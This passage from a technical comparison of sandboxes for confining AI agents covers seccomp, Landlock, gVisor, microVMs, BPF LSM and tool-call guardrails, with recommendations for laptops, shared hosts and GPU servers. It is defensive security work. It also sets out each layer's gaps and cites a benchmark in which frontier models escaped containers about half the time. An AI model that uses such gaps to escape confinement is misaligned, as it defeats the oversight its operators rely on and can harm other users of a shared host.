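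| gVisor | Each system call, most of which it carries out itself | Not for security rules | Usually the server's administrator | 2–5 ms per new connection, 20–40% on sequential reads | The host kernel's limits on the gVisor process |
| Small virtual machine | What enters and leaves the machine | No | Whoever controls virtualization on the host | Low hundreds of milliseconds to start | The host kernel's limits on the hypervisor process |
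| Tool-call guardrail | The requested tool and its arguments | Yes, in systems such as Sapien | Whoever controls the harness | At least one extra model call per task (Sapien) | Whatever confines the tools' processes |

For the first four methods, a kernel exploit can defeat the remaining protection too.

### seccomp filters

A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs at the start of each system call. It receives the call's number and arguments. For `openat`, the path argument is only an address in the process's memory, and the filter can't read the path stored there. Ana could therefore use seccomp to block all file opens, but not to block access to her SSH key while allowing access to her source code.

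The filter works well when the important argument is a plain number. The `socket` call passes the type of socket as a number, so even without root or BPF LSM, a filter could have refused the encryption sockets that Copy Fail needed. But a process can install a filter only for itself and its future children. Cloudflare had to protect programs that were already running, which BPF LSM could do.

*SysComb* (2026) compares seccomp with an eBPF system that filters system calls by number, both on a Linux 6.8 server. The system call `getpid`, which does almost no work, took 166 ns natively, 217 ns under seccomp, and 487 ns under an eBPF program that could refuse the call. That program uses the kernel's error-injection facility instead of LSM hooks, so the 487 ns figure doesn't measure the overhead of BPF LSM.

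The same test covered nine web servers, databases and other services. The 90th-percentile response time rose by 0.1 to 9.9% under seccomp and by 1.5 to 13.6% under the eBPF system. *SysComb* highlights the largest gap between the two in milliseconds, which occurred on Bind, a DNS server, and was 0.68% of its response time. On nginx, the gap was 13%.

#### Adding a supervisor

A seccomp filter can also pause a call and leave the decision to a user-space supervisor. This raised the time for `getpid` to 5,167 ns. The supervisor can read the path or address from the process's memory, but doing so brings back the time-of-check to time-of-use race.

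*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that avoids this race for network connections and doesn't require root. Its supervisor copies the destination, checks the copy, and makes the connection for the process. Landlock and an ordinary seccomp filter handle the fixed rules, so most system calls never reach the supervisor.

Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command on a six-core workstation. Redis, an in-memory database, showed no slowdown beyond the noise of the test. But when every network message passed through the supervisor, a short exchange between two local programs took 55 µs instead of 20 µs. This delay hardly matters for a call to a model, but it would slow a program that exchanges thousands of small messages with a local database.

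Sandlock can also capture an agent's file changes so the user can discard them later. By default, this mode sends each file open to the supervisor. If each trip takes 5 µs, as in the `getpid` test, 20,000 opens would add 0.1 seconds, about as much as ActPlane adds with 32 rules. Wang and Zheng didn't time a build in this mode.

### Landlock and Nono

With Landlock, a process gives the kernel a list of the directories it still needs and what it may do in each, and the kernel refuses everything else. Child processes inherit the restriction, and no later call can lift it, whereas root can detach an eBPF program.

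An ordinary process must also give up the ability to gain privileges through programs such as `su` before it can use Landlock. This restriction would have blocked the last step of Copy Fail as described earlier, but not the variant that alters a program run by root.

Landlock rules only grant access, which makes exceptions awkward. If Ana allows the project directory, she can't exclude the `.env` file inside it. She has to move the file elsewhere or allow the project's other contents one by one. Landlock also can't let the agent read `.env` and then cut off its network access, because it doesn't record what a process has read.

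*Locking Down Science Gateways with Landlock and Seccomp* (2025) found that Landlock did not slow a scientific program, which ran for about 92 seconds with or without it. Such programs tend to spend most of their time calculating, so the test is weak evidence of how much Landlock would slow a build that opens thousands of files. Seccomp covered UDP traffic and the `mount` call, which Landlock did not.

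Nono, an open-source sandbox for AI agents, uses Landlock on Linux and a similar feature called Seatbelt on macOS. According to Help Net Security's *Nono*, it can give each tool call its own file and network permissions, which expire when the call finishes. It can also give the tool a placeholder for a password or key. A proxy outside the sandbox then inserts the real credential into requests to the approved service.

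The stand-in removes much of the need for a rule like Ana's `.env` rule, since the agent has no real key to leak. The agent can still misuse the service, because the proxy adds the key to any request that its policy permits. The stand-in also doesn't protect data the agent has to read, such as `customers.csv`.

### AppArmor and SELinux

AppArmor and SELinux suit a program whose needs an administrator knows in advance. Either can stop an agent from reading SSH keys, and many Linux distributions already run one of them. SELinux can change a process's label when the process starts a different program, but not when it reads a file. Enforcing rules about data flow therefore requires something like ActPlane or ContractWarden.

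### A second kernel

gVisor is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. When an agent inside it opens a file, gVisor handles the system call and makes a smaller set of requests to the host's kernel. A flaw in Linux's own handling of a call is then harder to reach.

*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a healthcare deployment, reports an added 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new TCP connection and sequential file reads that took about 20 to 40% longer. It dismisses the slower reads because its agents spend most of their time waiting for the model, which takes 0.5 to 3 seconds to respond. A coding agent may spend longer on a build than on waiting for the model, so the same slowdown could be noticeable.

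A small virtual machine, or microVM, runs a complete guest kernel on virtual hardware with only a few devices. An agent that exploits a flaw in the guest kernel controls that guest but still has to break through the hypervisor to reach the host. *Tracekit Box* (2026) runs each agent job in its own microVM using Firecracker, a hypervisor that starts a microVM in the low hundreds of milliseconds.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which data leaked across the boundary between Firecracker virtual machines through the processor's internal buffers. One variant of the attack worked between virtual machines but not directly on the host.

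A virtual machine also doesn't check what the agent does inside it. If Ana shares her project directory with the guest, the agent can delete every file there. An eBPF program on the host wouldn't help much, because the host's kernel usually receives requests from the hypervisor process rather than the guest's individual file operations. The program would have to run in the guest, where an agent that becomes root may be able to remove it.

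*Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of Kata Containers because the host's kernel still handles some of gVisor's system calls. Kata Containers puts each container in a small virtual machine.

### ClawLess

*ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that agents can mount sophisticated attacks on any security mechanism and that malicious content will eventually turn them against their users. It places the agent in gVisor and runs any script the agent downloads in a second sandbox with fewer permissions. A solver checks the policy before use, for example to make sure a script never gets a permission the agent lacks.

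ClawLess uses eBPF to check system calls and to support rules that depend on earlier calls. A program runs at a tracepoint at the start of every system call, reads the call's number, and jumps to the handler for that call. The handler for `read` uses the file descriptor to find the file's path in a map, then checks the path against the policy. One rule, similar to Ana's `.env` rule, says that once the agent has read a sensitive file, it may never again write to an outbound socket.

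A program on this kind of tracepoint can't refuse a call, so another component, presumably gVisor, has to refuse it. Lu and colleagues don't explain how that happens, or how the eBPF program identifies the agent's original calls when gVisor carries out most of them itself.

Lu and colleagues report no measurements, so the overhead of combining gVisor with eBPF is unknown, as is the number of attacks the combination would stop. They chose gVisor partly because it had only one published vulnerability in ten years, compared with 37 for Docker. Docker probably receives far more scrutiny, which would exaggerate the difference. ClawLess also assumes that gVisor has no flaws, although Lu and colleagues concede that all software has flaws.

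### What tool-call guardrails add

A guardrail can use the meaning of an agent's action, which a system call does not carry. In an example from Tiffany and colleagues, a user asks an agent to refund last week's payment. Sapien can limit the transfer to a sender and amount that appear in last week's transactions, whereas an eBPF program would receive only encrypted traffic to the bank.

In exchange, Sapien assumes that every tool behaves as documented and that the agent can't bypass the harness. Both assumptions are hard to defend when a tool can run arbitrary shell commands, as the earlier tests with scripts showed.

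### Recommendations from autumn 2026

Red Hat and several Kubernetes projects recommend combining layers, but they disagree about BPF LSM. *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* (Ableidinger, September 2026) lists containment, identity and governance as the three parts of agent security. For containment, version 3.5 of Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform includes an early preview of OpenShell, an open-source sandbox. Red Hat describes OpenShell's kernel layer as Landlock, seccomp and a separate network for each sandbox, with no BPF LSM. A policy engine for network requests and a guardrail that checks tool calls sit above the kernel layer.

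OpenShell blocks all outbound connections by default. When it refuses one, it sends the agent a message naming the missing rule, and the agent can propose a narrow addition for a developer to approve from outside the sandbox. ActPlane's agents can only tighten the rules they inherit. OpenShell's approach is more convenient, but a hijacked agent could send plausible requests until the developer approves one.

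Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers across many servers, has no single official recommendation for confining agents. *Extending Kubernetes policy enforcement to runtime security for AI workloads* (2026) appeared in October on the blog of CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes. It opens with the same words as an August announcement from Nirmata, a company that sells policy tools, so it is best read as a vendor's proposal.

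*Introducing Nirmata Runtime for Kyverno* (Bugwadia, 2026) recommends BPF LSM for blocking programs and file opens. Other eBPF programs, attached to each container's cgroup, restrict the network and don't need BPF LSM. Every policy starts in a mode that only reports what it would have blocked. Bugwadia also recommends checking a container's configuration before the container starts and routing traffic to models through a gateway. Tigera's *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents* also argues for a gateway.

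Kubewarden, another Kubernetes security project, added an eBPF tool in November that limits which programs a container may run. *Kubewarden is expanding into runtime security* (Čermák and Krug, 2026) describes how the tool first learns which programs the container normally runs, then reports any others, and finally blocks them. This suits a web server that runs the same few programs every day, but a coding agent may need a program that isn't on the list, such as a new compiler. Any useful list for an agent would also have to include a shell, which the agent could use to do a lot of damage.

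### A coding agent on a developer's laptop

Ana should run her agent in a sandbox built on Landlock and seccomp, such as Nono or Sandlock. The sandbox can hide her SSH keys and the rest of her home directory without an administrator password or a change to the boot settings. A credential proxy keeps real keys out of the agent's reach. A guardrail asks for confirmation before remote actions, such as deleting a repository, which neither Landlock nor seccomp can interpret.

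This choice is also faster if each command gets its own sandbox. In Wang and Zheng's test, a trivial command took about 6 milliseconds in Sandlock and roughly 260 in a new Docker container. At 30 commands a minute, Docker would add nearly 8 seconds and Sandlock about 0.15 seconds. The gap mostly disappears if Ana keeps one container open for the whole session.

For most developers, confining an agent with BPF LSM isn't worth the upkeep. Ana would have to maintain privileged software, check it after kernel updates and fix rules that interrupt her work. Its main advantage is that rules can depend on earlier actions, but she can often get the same result more simply. For example, her code-hosting service can refuse to merge untested code, and the agent can't change that rule without administrator rights there. BPF LSM makes sense if the agent must read confidential data locally and also needs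 the network, since ContractWarden can block network access for the processes that may have received the data and leave it on for the rest.

BPF LSM isn't available on a Mac, so the choice is between Seatbelt and a virtual machine. *SideKernel* (2026) tested five microVM sandboxes on 23 things a developer might need to do. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel itself passed 19, while the other three passed 12. A virtual machine gives stronger protection against a kernel exploit, but some of Ana's tools may not work in it.

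### Many customers' agents on shared servers

A company that hosts agents for customers who don't trust one another should give each customer a separate virtual machine, or one for each job if the jobs are short. The main reason is the shared-kernel problem, which recent tests suggest is serious. LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI* cites a benchmark of 18 container-escape scenarios in which Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 each escaped about half the time. Frontier models always escaped when containers had common configuration mistakes, such as being given full privileges. Many of these mistakes allow escape without a kernel flaw, so careful configuration matters too.

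Starting a virtual machine adds at most 1% to a job's running time if startup takes 200 milliseconds and the job involves ten model turns of 2 to 10 seconds each. Each virtual machine also needs its own memory, which limits how many fit on a server. Where the cloud provider doesn't allow customers to run virtual machines, gVisor is the next best choice. Wang and Zheng, whose own product is a lighter sandbox, also recommend a microVM for isolating hostile customers.

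The host should run a proxy that limits each guest's connections and holds its credentials. *Tracekit Box* gives the guest a placeholder credential, which the proxy replaces with the real one only in requests to the exact servers on its list. In Kubernetes, the company should also turn off the access tokens that containers receive by default. Red Hat (2026) warns that an attacker who takes over an agent can use such a token to move through the cluster, and most agents don't need one.

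BPF LSM is optional inside the guest. It is useful when one customer's agents share a virtual machine but need different permissions, or when the customer wants rules about the flow of data. It adds little for short jobs with one agent and a disposable disk. It is more worthwhile when all the agents belong to one company and run in ordinary containers, because it gives each container its own restrictions and a central team can spread the upkeep of one kernel version and one set of rules over hundreds of servers. The containers still share a kernel, so the risk of sharing one remains.

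### A model server on graphics processors

A model server usually runs the same few programs and exchanges data with a known gateway. It should not run agent tools, because a compromised tool would be next to the model and other customers' prompts. If several customers share the hardware, each server should run in a virtual machine with direct access to its own GPU (passthrough). A flaw in the GPU driver would then expose the guest's kernel before the host's. LinuxInsider describes passthrough's speed as near native.

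Network rules should let the server connect only to the gateway and the storage that holds the model. A fixed AppArmor or SELinux profile can restrict the files and programs it uses. Together, these layers cover most of what BPF LSM would do, because the access the server needs rarely depends on its earlier actions.

A list of permitted programs helps only after a break-in, when it limits some of what the attacker can do. *PHP2Shell* (Čermák, 2026) tested Kubewarden's tool against a simulated attack on PHP, a language used to build many websites. The tool can stop a hijacked PHP process from starting a shell, but it can't stop the attacker's code from running inside that process. On a model server, such code could read the model and customers' prompts from memory without starting another program.

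A permanent BPF LSM policy is therefore least worthwhile here, unless the company already maintains one across its other servers. Including `bpf` in the list of security modules at boot is still useful, because if researchers disclose another flaw like Copy Fail, the operator may be able to block it without restarting a busy GPU server. Until then, the overhead is small because a model server triggers few hooks.
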